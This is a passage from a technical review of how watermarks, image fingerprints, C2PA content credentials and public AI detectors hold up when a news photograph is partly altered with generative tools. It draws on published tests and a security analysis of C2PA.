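All these generative edits came from one inpainting pipeline. W-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of eleven watermarks, covers more ways of redrawing a picture, including local and global editing, turning a still picture into a video, and regeneration, in which a generator reproduces the picture without being asked to change it. The same paper proposes a watermark, VINE, which builds on a pretrained image generator and is trained to withstand simpler kinds of damage that stand in for editing. SafeMark instead trains the editor to preserve the watermark, which helps only if the person editing the picture uses such an editor.

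Some watermarks survive without any such training. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, tested eight that are embedded in the generator's starting noise. A diffusion model turns a grid of random numbers into a picture step by step, and these methods arrange the starting numbers in a secret pattern. A detector runs the process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting grid, then checks it for the pattern.

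Lee and Cho started from 100 captions and made one edit per caption in each of five categories, such as swapping an object or changing the style. They repeated this with five editors, which work from text with no selected region. The table shows the lowest and highest share of marks that the detectors still found across the five editors. The second column gives the results straight after the edit, and the third gives the average after seven further kinds of damage, including JPEG compression and blurring, each applied separately.

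| Watermark | Found after the edit | Found after the edit and further damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG, T2S, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

These results look like the opposite of the inpainting results, since seven of the eight marks survive editors that redraw the frame. Part of the difference lies in how much the mark changes the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues and Lee and Cho both cite a 2024 proof that regeneration removes marks that alter an image only slightly. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that the mark has moved the picture's numbers by a total distance $d$ and that the editor adds random noise with standard deviation $s$ to each number before rebuilding the picture. No detector, however clever, can then tell marked from unmarked pictures with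 a success rate above

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is half of $s$, that is 60%, barely better than guessing, and if $d$ is six times $s$, it is 99.9%. An invisible residual has to keep $d$ small. A mark in the starting noise doesn't, because it helps decide what picture the generator makes in the first place and there is no unmarked version for it to resemble.

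The tests also used different standards for detection. Lee and Cho counted a mark as found if its score beat a threshold meant to limit false detections to 1% of unmarked pictures, ten times the 0.1% rate for an evidence score of 3. On fresh unmarked pictures, the false detection rate for five of the methods was 1.7 to 3.4%. Detecting a mark is also easier than reading a payload that leads to one registry entry.

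The same watermark can score differently depending on the editor. Tree-Ring's lowest score, 63%, came from Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses parts of the original generation to keep the layout. Its highest, 80%, came from the same editor with an added step that helps it reconstruct the input picture. The two versions changed pictures by nearly the same amount, 0.282 and 0.283 on a standard scale of perceptual distance, so how much an edit changes a picture's appearance is a poor guide to whether the watermark is still there.

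Repeated edits wear a mark down before detection starts to fail. Lee and Cho followed this with a measure of how far the scores of marked pictures lie from those of unmarked ones,

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{marked}}-\mu_{\text{unmarked}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{marked}}+\sigma^2_{\text{unmarked}}\right)}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean score and each $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores. One edit cut $d'$ to between 56 and 70% of its original value for the six methods where the measure was informative. After five edits in a row, the detector for Tree-Ring found 6% of the marks, down from 98%, but five other methods still scored 100%. Embedding two of the marks more strongly raised $d'$ after editing in every case, at some cost in picture quality.

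A newspaper can't apply these methods directly to its photographs, because a camera doesn't start from a grid of random numbers. ZoDiac searches for a starting grid that reproduces an existing picture, then marks that grid. The published photograph would then come out of an image generator's decoder. It would carry a durable mark but might be falsely labelled as AI-generated, a result Nebioglu and colleagues produced by passing photographs through such a decoder.

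### When the editing tool adds the mark

Yao and colleagues classify SynthID, which Google's editing tools add, as a watermark that covers the whole image. According to *Seeing the Edit*, Google says that images from its Nano Banana editor carry SynthID, and designs the watermark to resist common image changes.

Even a watermark that can spread over a full picture may cover only part of a partly edited photograph, depending on when the tool adds it. If the tool adds it after assembling the picture, the watermark covers the courthouse as well as the edited face. If the tool marks the generated face before pasting it into the photograph, the watermark covers only the face.

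Google warns that its Reimagine tool may not label a change to a small flower. The size of the flower shouldn't matter if the watermark always covered the whole frame, so the mark may cover only the edited part, or the tool may skip it for very small edits. Nano Banana redraws the whole picture, so a mark on its output would more likely cover everything.

*Seeing the Edit* comes closest to testing this, though it studies edit detection rather than SynthID. Its researchers trained two forensic programs, TruFor and MVSS-Net, on 10,000 Nano Banana edits. They then made several versions of each of 630 other edits, all resized and compressed in the same way. One was the complete edit. In another, they restored the original pixels in the edited region but kept the editor's output everywhere else. In a third, they pasted only the edited region into the untouched photograph. The programs had to tell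 each version from the source photograph. The scores are AUCs, for which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Version | TruFor | MVSS-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Complete edit | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Edit undone, the rest from the editor | 82.4 | 98.5 |
| Edited region only, the rest original | 71.9 | 92.1 |
| Control for the seam, no edit | 49.0 | 50.7 |

Both programs detected the version without an edit more easily than the version that contained only the edit. Nano Banana therefore leaves a trace over the whole frame, but the trace may not be SynthID. The researchers could not read the watermark, so they looked for indirect evidence.

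The researchers first compressed, shrank and cropped the pictures. TruFor's score fell from 82 to 73 after strong JPEG compression and to 57 at half size, so the trace it relied on doesn't behave like a signal built to survive such damage. MVSS-Net's score stayed at about 98 in both cases and fell substantially only when the pictures were cropped to half their width and height, as one might expect with a watermark. The two programs may have learned different cues.

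Next, they edited 450 photographs with Qwen-Image-Edit, using code that adds no watermark, and retrained the programs. The retrained programs also detected pictures in which the edit had been undone, though less reliably, with scores of 63 and 61. So redrawing can leave a trace without a watermark, and SynthID may or may not add to the trace that Nano Banana leaves. The experiment shows that the editor altered the whole frame, but it doesn't establish where SynthID's signal lies.

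If SynthID covers the whole frame of a Nano Banana edit, even a perfect detector couldn't show that the mayor's face was the part edited.

### Marks that break where someone edits

Unlike SynthID, fragile watermarks are designed to break when a picture is edited. The newspaper embeds a signal that software can check piece by piece, and the pieces that fail show where someone has changed the picture. The subtraction in the registry tests requires a copy of the original photograph, but this check does not.

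A simple watermark might divide a picture into 64 tiles and hide 16 known bits in each. After a splice, the bits in the replaced tiles are random, so about half of them will be wrong. Software that flags any tile with at least five wrong bits would catch 96% of the replaced tiles, by the same coin-toss calculation as before.

Compression causes errors too. If it flips 5% of the bits, the software wrongly flags fewer than one intact tile in a thousand. If heavier compression flips 20%, the software wrongly flags about 20% of intact tiles, or 13 tiles in an unedited picture. The mayor's face covers less than the area of three tiles, so flags caused by her tears would be impossible to tell from the false alarms. A designer can raise the limit, but then the software misses more real edits. A fragile mark has to break under an edit but survive a platform's recompression, and the margin between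 the two can be narrow.

An editor that redraws the whole frame removes even that margin. The bits become random in every tile, so the software flags nearly every tile, and the checker learns that the picture was changed but not where. The map of flagged tiles would look the same whether the stranger had added tears or a generator had only removed some dust.

OmniGuard embeds both a robust payload and a fragile signal. In the local-watermark benchmark, its robust payload scored below 3 under every group of ordinary processing. The benchmark didn't test the complete system fairly, because the team confined the payload to a small region. The team also left OmniGuard's map of the damage out of the scoring, because the map marks edited areas rather than watermarked ones. TAG, one of the eight marks in starting noise, also aims to reveal tampering. Lee and Cho detected its mark after every edit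 they tried, but they didn't measure whether it showed where the edit was.

Someone could also copy a genuine mark onto a picture the newspaper never took. SEAL, another recent design, ties the check to what the picture shows, so a mark moved to a different scene should fail. Adding tears to a face in the same courthouse scene changes the meaning much less and would be harder for any such check to catch.

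### Watermark and fingerprint on the same copies

A newspaper could use both a watermark and a fingerprint, in the hope that one works where the other fails. Kazempourradi and colleagues, whose employer sells provenance software, tested this on their registered product photographs. They marked each one with TrustMark, applied all their transformations, and recorded which copies each method could identify. The transformations, such as cropping, compression and rotation, altered the whole picture, so the results don't show how often either method would identify a partly edited photograph.

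TrustMark returned the exact key for 62% of the copies, and DINOv2-S, the general-purpose neural fingerprint, identified 61%. At least one of them worked for 69%. If the two had failed independently, that figure would have been about 85% ($1 - 0.38 \times 0.39 = 0.85$). It was much lower because both failed after the same treatments, including large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, and being pasted onto another photograph.

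Where the watermark and the fingerprint differed, the watermark did better with added noise, changes of perspective, simulated re-capture, and emoji and text overlays. The overlays are the closest of these treatments to a partial edit, because they cover one area and leave the rest unchanged. The fingerprint did better with meme layouts, added borders, a five-degree rotation and skewing, which shift the picture relative to the grid TrustMark's decoder uses.

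Generative edits would probably reverse that. A complete redraw wipes out the watermark's faint residual but barely changes the layout that a fingerprint describes, so the fingerprint should still lead to the calm photograph. This combination would help most with the crying mayor, but the experiment didn't include it.

Using watermarks and fingerprints together has a drawback, because embedding a watermark slightly changes the photograph. The researchers compared each photograph's fingerprint before and after marking, and the last column shows how often the two no longer matched.

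| Fingerprint | Copies identified by the fingerprint | By fingerprint or watermark | No longer matching after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 61% | 69% | 5.7% |
| SSCD | 68% | 72% | 17.7% |
| PDQ | 49% | 64% | 0.3% |
| ISCC, 64 bits | 47% | 66% | 62.0% |

The researchers attribute ISCC's 62% to its sensitive border trimming, so the figure would probably be lower for the courthouse picture. PDQ blurs images, which is presumably why almost all its hashes stayed within the threshold after watermarking.

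TrustMark's decoder also returned a valid-looking key for 2.7% of copies of photographs that nobody had marked or registered. A service can avoid reporting these as real marks by checking that the key is registered before trusting it. TrustMark's keys have 61 bits, and if false keys are spread evenly over all the possibilities, the chance that one matches any of ten million registered keys is about four in a trillion.

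The damage to fingerprints is just as easy to avoid. The newspaper has to add the watermark before computing the fingerprint, because readers will copy the marked photograph. When the registry instead held the ISCC codes of the unmarked originals, the share of altered copies that ISCC identified fell from 47% to 19%.

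## Analyses of signed edit histories

A watermark or fingerprint can lead a checker from an edited photograph to a registry entry, but neither shows what changes were made to the picture. If the entry holds a C2PA manifest, the checker can see which device took the photograph, which programs opened it and what they did to it, as long as each program recorded its work.

### From the camera to the upload

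Suppose the photojournalist's camera, the newspaper's editing program and the stranger's editing program all support C2PA. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) describes a manifest with three parts. The assertions are statements about the picture, for example that a certain camera model took it or that someone cropped it. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one. The claim signature is the signer's digital signature on the claim.

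One of the assertions is the hard binding. The software hashes the file's bytes but leaves out the stretch that holds the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself. If the file has $n$ bytes and the omitted stretch starts at byte $s$ and is $\ell$ bytes long, the stored value is

$$h=\text{SHA-256}\left(b_0\ldots b_{s-1}\;\Vert\;b_{s+\ell}\ldots b_{n-1}\right).$$

In a sample from *Writing assertions and actions*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation for an open-source C2PA toolkit, $s$ is 20 and $\ell$ is 51,179. Retouching the mayor's cheek changes $h$. A forger could write the new value into the manifest, but the hash of that assertion would then no longer match the one in the claim. Correcting the claim would invalidate the signature, and only someone with the private key can make a new one.

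The table follows the courthouse photograph through four stages.

| Stage | Action and digital source type | Ingredient | File the hard binding covers | What a checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera saves the photograph | `c2pa.created`, `digitalCapture` | None | The camera's file | A photograph with a valid camera signature |
| The newspaper crops and exports it | `c2pa.opened`, then a crop | The camera's photograph, `parentOf` | The newspaper's file | A cropped photograph, with the camera's record behind it |
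| The stranger adds tears with a generative tool and exports it | `c2pa.opened`, then `c2pa.edited` with `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | The newspaper's photograph, `parentOf` | The stranger's file | An edit made partly with AI, with two older records behind it |
| A platform recompresses the upload | Nothing new | Nothing new | A file that the checker doesn't have | No record, or a failed hash check |

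C2PA requires every standard manifest to record whether software created the file or opened an existing one. A newly created picture also needs a digital source type. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news, maintains the list of source types, in which `digitalCapture` means an ordinary digital photograph.

The newspaper's program adds a second manifest and keeps the first. Validators, the programs that check manifests, can test only the newest hard binding against the file, because the camera's hash is of an earlier file that the checker doesn't have. They can still verify the camera's signature and confirm that nobody has altered the older manifest. But the newspaper's program was the last to compare the camera's pixels with the camera's hash, so the checker has to rely on the result that program stored in the new manifest.

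C2PA's implementation guidance suggests recording inpainting as either `c2pa.edited` or `c2pa.placed`, with a source type for composites made partly with AI. IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* introduces this type as "Composite with Trained Algorithmic Media". Google's definition, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024), covers AI-generated media combined with other media, for example by inpainting. A wholly generated picture gets `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. The implementation guidance misspells the composite code as `compositedWith…`, with an extra "d". If the developer of an editing program copied that spelling, software that looks for the correct code would miss the edit.

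If someone edits a photograph by pasting in a face from another one, the manifest can list that second photograph as another ingredient, with the relationship `componentOf`. A checker can then identify this donor image without a provenance search, and donors are the images those searches have been worst at finding. For a generative edit, an `inputTo` ingredient can store the instruction the editor typed.

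Editors that redraw the whole picture are harder to describe. They could record the calm photograph as the parent and the tears as an edit, or they could record the photograph as an input to a model that created a new picture, with the source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. Both seem to fit C2PA's definitions, but the second would make a mostly real photograph look wholly artificial.

Even an accurate record may not show where the edit is. The specification lets software attach a region of interest to a change but doesn't require it, and a `c2pa.edited` action without further detail could describe almost any change. C2PA recommends adding a free-text description to such generic actions, but its example, "Paintbrush tool", wouldn't tell the checker much. If the manifests include thumbnails, those may help more, because the checker can compare the calm face with the tearful one. But in a thumbnail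 200 pixels wide, the mayor's face would be about 40 pixels across, which might show an open mouth but not tears.

C2PA recommends showing this information to viewers at four levels of detail. The first level shows only that credentials are present and whether they pass validation. The calm and crying pictures both have valid records, so they look equally sound at that level. Viewers see the AI edit only when they open the summary at the second level.

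C2PA distinguishes non-editorial transformations, such as re-encoding and scaling, from editorial ones, which change a picture's intent or meaning. Either kind breaks the hard binding, so the binding is of little use once a platform has recompressed an uploaded picture.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the bytes that the hash covers. It doesn't prove that the statements are true or complete. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists creating, editing, cropping and resizing among the changes a credential can record, but software has to write each entry. If the stranger adds the tears in a program without C2PA support, the credential won't record that edit. A C2PA program that opens the result later will sign a record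 that starts from the picture of the mayor in tears. Validators mark a starting picture like this with the code `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, but they use the same code for an old photograph that never had a manifest.

The signer may not vouch for every statement in a Content Credential. The specification separates created assertions, which the signer makes, from gathered assertions, which the software only collects. By default, the Content Authenticity Initiative's toolkit treats the hard binding, which ties the credential to a specific file, as created and everything else as gathered. With those settings, the signer vouches for which file it signed but not for the edit history.

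The signer is often a company or a device, and naming the photographer requires a separate identity assertion. Anyone can generate a key and make a mathematically correct signature with it, so validators warn if the issuer isn't on their trust list.

Some gaps in a record are legitimate. A publisher can redact an assertion, such as the location, and the next manifest records the redaction. C2PA advises against replacing all earlier manifests but accepts that a publisher might want to leave only its own details. The courthouse photograph would then carry the newspaper's name but no details from the camera.

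C2PA states as a principle that its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad, only whether it belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering. Its use of the word "authenticity" can suggest more than that. The specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, use the word for whether content truthfully represents real events. The picture of the crying mayor could be authentic in C2PA's sense and still show something that never happened.

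### Records that contradict a watermark

If a manifest omits an AI tool's involvement, a watermark from that tool may reveal it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* with 500 pictures they generated with Stable Diffusion XL. They marked the pictures with PixelSeal and treated the mark as a sign of AI origin. They then gave some copies a manifest that declared the AI generation and others a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program.

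The researchers sorted pictures by whether they had a valid manifest and whether they had a readable watermark. They then split the pictures that had both by whether the manifest disclosed the use of AI.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark found | Researchers' name | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent Zone | 500 |
| No | Yes | Fragile Provenance | 500 |
| Yes | No | Authenticated Content | 0 |
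| Yes, AI declared | Yes | Verified Synthetic | 500 |
| Yes, AI not declared | Yes | Authenticated Fake | 2,000 |

The last row includes 1,500 pictures that the team compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

They also uploaded a picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. With the honest manifest, the site labelled the picture as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it reported a human edit and did not mention AI. In both cases, its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the team's self-made certificate.

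As a remedy, the team proposes a joint check, in which software reads both the manifest and the watermark and flags any picture whose watermark indicates AI but whose manifest doesn't. This check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly, but the test was easy because marked and unmarked pictures were far apart. The detector counted a mark as present if at least 75% of its 256 bits were right. Random bits would reach that threshold less than once in $10^{15}$ tries, and no marked picture fell below 90%. The result shows that the rule works as designed, but not how often real pictures carry such contradictions.

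Nemecek and colleagues argue that the specification permits signers to leave out a picture's AI origin. C2PA's implementation guidance is stricter and calls for a source type whenever software creates a picture with content in it. But a program that only opens an existing picture may have no information about its origin, so an AI origin can still go unrecorded.

All the test pictures were wholly generated, and the rule would work less well on partial edits. If a tool watermarked only the mayor's face, a detector that reads the whole frame would find most of the bits scrambled. In the earlier toy model, 4% of the bits would survive, and the expected agreement would be 52%. The check would then label the crying picture "Authenticated Content".

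The rule can also make the opposite error. It looks for `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, but an accurate record of inpainting uses `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. Software that applied the rule literally would label a fully disclosed edit an "Authenticated Fake". It would give the same label to a real photograph if someone had erased a speck of dust with a tool that adds a watermark but writes no record. For partial edits, a mismatch is better treated as a reason to look more closely.

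Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require programs to check for existing watermarks before they sign. That would catch the problem earlier, but every signing program would need access to many companies' watermark detectors.

### The camera that signed an AI picture

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure function let it sign pictures it hadn't taken. He first got a valid signature on a picture taken with a camera that had no signing certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of a screen.

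Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces its notice, and heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes a flaw that Nikon could not easily fix. Later that month Nikon told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, and that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was the safe choice, but honest photographers also lost the credentials on their genuine pictures.

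After the suspension, cameras that already had a certificate could still sign photographs with it until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's online service.

Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocation. PetaPixel reports that the C2PA toolkit included code for this check, but the available validation tools did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to run the check by default, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

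Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, later ran one of the signed AI pictures through two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

If someone had used the flaw on the image of the crying mayor, its record would have shown an unedited photograph straight from a Nikon camera. The newspaper could have produced its own signed photograph, but the two signatures alone would not have shown which scene was real.

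C2PA's implementation guidance strongly recommends attaching a trusted timestamp and proof of the certificate's status at the moment of signing. A validator can then accept the signature even if the issuer revokes the certificate later. This protects genuine photographs when a key leaks after they were taken. But if a flawed camera signed a fake before anyone knew of the flaw, that signature would also stay valid unless the issuer backdated the revocation.

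### The 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, some validators, and C2PA's programme for certifying products. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works for the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, had already published a critique of C2PA in 2024. The study includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. Formal analysis uses mathematics to check whether a protocol's rules guarantee what they should.

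The team identified two security claims in C2PA's specifications, that validators should detect tampering with the manifest and that they should detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They added three goals they consider essential: validators should agree with the signer on the time of signing, agree with one another, and detect a change to any part of the file. They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five.

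The table applies their main findings to the courthouse picture.

| Weakness | Possible effect on the courthouse picture | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Validators don't have to check for revoked certificates | A fake signed with a stolen newspaper key passes as genuine | Require the check, using methods that protect privacy |
| Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp | Someone replaces the date without detection | Bind the time securely to the content |
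| The hash can leave out metadata | Someone moves the scene to another city | Protect the whole file, with extra signatures for redactions |
| Certified validators give contradictory results | One tool accepts the picture and another rejects it | Require consistent results |
| Certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves | A certified program skips a check that it should make | Commission independent security audits |

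None of these weaknesses lets someone alter the mayor's face and keep the newspaper's existing signature valid. The hash still covers the pixels, because C2PA lets software leave out only the manifest, padding and metadata. The finding that all five goals fail depends largely on revocation, because someone with a compromised key can sign anything. For partial edits, the main danger among these weaknesses is that someone could add a new signature to an altered picture.

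The metadata gap allows deception without any edit to the pixels. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, a certified camera phone, stored the location outside the hashed part of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its pictures, and a certified validator displayed the false location without flagging it. Someone could use this method to change the location on a genuine photograph of the mayor to a different courthouse, and comparing its pixels with the original's would show no difference.

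Records can also stop validating as they age. The team checked a picture from a C2PA pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State, which passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. The C2PA specification gives an example of a camera manifest that stays valid indefinitely, but lasting validation relies on trusted timestamps, which show that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. A newspaper that omits the timestamp could find that its archive no longer verifies when a dispute arises.

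Some of the weaknesses follow from deliberate choices. Golaszewski and colleagues explain that C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because an online query about one certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. They argue that having validators download a complete list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids this. Likewise, leaving the location out of the hash lets a photographer remove it later without breaking the signature, which matters for someone photographing a protest. The team's additional signatures would also allow this, while protecting the location from forgery.

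C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the team's suggested changes, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. Under version 2.3, a validator must issue an informational code when the hash leaves out metadata, though this helps viewers only if the program displays the code. C2PA also says that version 2.3 gives users more specific details about changes such as resizing, markup and redactions. These details would help the checker with the mayor's face, provided that the editing software reports them.

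Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. For the courthouse photograph, it seems reasonable to apply a narrower rule and treat a valid record from the newspaper, confirmed by a validator that checks revocation, as good evidence that the newspaper signed that file.

### Recovering a lost record

If a platform removes the manifest, a soft binding may lead to a stored copy through a lookup that C2PA describes. This works only if the newspaper put the manifest in a repository and either watermarked the picture or stored its fingerprint.

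1. The checker's software decides which watermarking or fingerprinting methods to try.
2. It reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint.
3. It finds the lookup service for that method, sends the result and receives any matching manifests.

There is no central repository, so the software needs information on which methods and services exist. C2PA keeps an official list of methods, which had 53 entries in September 2026 and 57 by early November. The November list has 48 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. Only 32 of its entries cover still images, and just five of those give the address of a lookup service.

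Developers propose their own methods for the list, and the entries include no results from a shared test. The list includes TrustMark, ISCC and a service based on PixelSeal, but not PDQ, SSCD, DINOv2 or Google's SynthID. One of its five image fingerprints uses SHA-256. If that is an ordinary cryptographic hash of the content, any recompression will change it, and it will fail in the situation soft bindings are meant for. Another fingerprint, from Adobe, links to a research paper on visualising editorial changes, which is closer to what a checker needs for a partial edit.

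C2PA illustrates the benefit with a photograph of a damaged monument. Someone posts a screenshot of it to support a false story. The platform strips the manifest, but the watermark survives, and a reader's browser uses it to retrieve the photographer's record. The pixels still show the original scene, so the record correctly describes the picture and shows that the story is false.

The same mechanism can mislead viewers in the case of the crying mayor. If the newspaper's watermark survives the edit, it still links the edited copy to the calm photograph's record, and the browser may display the newspaper's credentials beside an altered face that the newspaper never published.

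C2PA offers a safeguard against watermarks copied onto another picture. The newspaper can store a fingerprint in the manifest, and software can compare it with the fingerprint of the suspect picture. If they don't match, someone has modified the picture or the record belongs to a different one. A match doesn't prove that the picture is unedited, because fingerprints tolerate small edits. This check would expose a watermark copied onto a different scene, but it would probably miss an edit as small as the mayor's tears.

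C2PA acknowledges that soft bindings are inexact. It forbids using them in place of hard bindings and recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, for instance by comparing the picture with a thumbnail in the manifest. That review is the main protection against an inherited record, but it depends on someone noticing a difference between the two images, and a reader who has just seen a familiar newspaper's name may not look for one.

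Recovering the original manifest can also expose a false record. In another of C2PA's scenarios, someone replaces the manifest on a video of civil unrest with a newly signed one to pass the video off as recent. A news producer computes the video's soft binding, uses it to find the original manifest, and sees that the original has an older timestamp. The same lookup could show that the calm photograph existed before the crying one. Golaszewski and colleagues' finding about timestamps makes this comparison less reliable if the dates come from copies in circulation, so the checker should take the newspaper's date from the repository.

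The repository also creates a privacy risk. If the newspaper removed the photojournalist's location from the published version, a soft binding might lead someone to an earlier manifest that still contains it. C2PA therefore recommends letting creators redact records and decide which ones the public can search.

A thumbnail may be too small to show the mayor's tears, so the comparison would be much more reliable if the repository also linked to the full-size original. Software could then subtract the original from the suspect picture, as in Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, and mark the face before displaying the newspaper's name.

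## Tests of platforms and public detectors

A newspaper's stored record is useful only if the services that handle a picture preserve its marks and tell people what they find. Journalists and researchers have tested some of these services from outside. Most of these tests used wholly generated pictures, so only some of their findings apply to the picture of the crying mayor.

### Detectors for one company's watermark

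In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, and a preview of a public tool that checks whether a picture came from Meta's AI. The tool looks for Content Seal, an invisible watermark that Meta embeds in every Muse Image picture. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, tested the tool for Reuters on 40 generated pictures. It verified all 40 before cropping, but missed 22 (55%) after the reporters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size.

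The Reuters test used only 40 pictures, so the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 70%. AI or Not ran a similar test on 205 generated pictures and reported that Meta's tool caught 35% of the cropped ones, compared with 45% in the Reuters test. AI or Not sells a competing detector, so it has an interest in a low figure, but the gap could easily be due to chance or different crops.

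Meta's website had said that the tool could identify pictures even after cropping, but Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Heavy crops are common. Cropping a 3:2 landscape press photograph to a full-height 9:16 vertical picture for a phone screen keeps only 37.5% of it.

None of the 40 pictures was a partial edit, but a partial edit, like a crop, can contain just a fragment of a watermarked picture. Suppose the stranger asks Muse Image for a portrait of the mayor in tears, cuts out the face and pastes it into the newspaper's photograph. The face has lost most of the watermark's signal and is no longer in the position it had when the software added the mark.

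The comparison is imperfect because a crop contains only marked pixels, whereas 96% of the courthouse picture would be unmarked. The simple spread-spectrum watermark described earlier shows roughly how much this matters. In a complete picture, its signal was 20 times as strong as the noise. The table gives the same ratio for fragments, on the generous assumption that the detector can align each one with the secret pattern.

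| What the detector reads | Signal relative to noise |
|---|---|
| Complete watermarked picture | 20 |
| Half of it | 14 |
| A third of it | 12 |
| A marked face on 4% of an unmarked photograph, whole frame | 0.8 |
| The same face, cropped out first | 4 |

In this model, the crops that Reuters used would keep plenty of signal. Content Seal works differently, but misalignment seems a more likely cause of the misses than lost pixels. Misalignment also reduced TrustMark to chance in Kazempourradi and colleagues' cropping test. A pasted face would be misaligned too, and probably shrunk, so the detector would miss pasted faces more often than it missed these crops unless it searches for small marked regions. A checker could improve the chance of detection by uploading only the face.

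The Reuters figure is too pessimistic for small edits to Muse Image pictures. If someone changes only the text on a sign, for example, the watermark stays in place over almost the whole frame, so the detector should still find it. If a Meta tool edits a real photograph, detection will depend mainly on whether the tool watermarks the whole frame or only the new part, which the test didn't cover.

A detector like Meta's recognises only its own company's pictures, so a checker who doesn't know which program someone used has to try several. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS published a census of these tools on 12 August 2026. They chose thirteen companies with enough monthly traffic to fall under a new California law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney, along with makers of AI avatars and audio.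 Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The team ran 243 tests and found that only one of the other six companies' detectors identified every image made by its own company's generator.

That last result may be less bad than it sounds, since a detector that missed a single image would count as a failure. For partial edits, the number of missing detectors matters more. If the stranger used a program from one of the seven companies, no dedicated public tool could read any mark it left. The tools would also miss edits made with open models that add no mark, so a clean result from all six detectors is little evidence that the mayor's face is unedited.

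EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), surveyed the main tools in summer 2026. OpenAI now embeds Google's SynthID watermark in its own output, but its detector still recognises only OpenAI's content. TikTok's detector covers programs from its parent company, ByteDance, including the editing app CapCut. Both detectors cover edited pictures as well as generated ones. The EBU also saw Google's detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

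### Detectors that judge the pixels

Other public tools look for traces of AI in pictures with or without a watermark. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans of images, video and audio with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools recognised that a simple picture of two people laughing was AI-generated, but ChatGPT, which had made it, did not. The tools were generally better at recognising real pictures than fake ones.

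The reporters also tested real photographs edited with AI, and most detectors missed the alterations. Most also judged the White House's altered arrest photograph to be real. This is the test of working services most relevant to partial edits, but it is imprecise because it gives no exact detection rate and the size of the edits could matter a good deal. Several companies told the newspaper they were about to release better models, so the result may already be out of date.

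Nebioglu and colleagues' tests of Hive suggest that detectors relying on traces across the whole frame tend to fail to flag a photograph in which only the face has been replaced.

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested three free forensic programs that journalists and investigators use. The programs draw maps of compression errors, noise or repeated patterns, which a person has to interpret to reach a verdict. Investigators with law enforcement experience interpreted the maps for 100 pictures, of which 37 were real, including some with ordinary edits.

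| Program | Tampered photographs flagged, out of 19 | Real photographs cleared, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 16 | 26 |
| FotoForensics | 15 | 21 |
| InVID & WeVerify | 16 | 14 |

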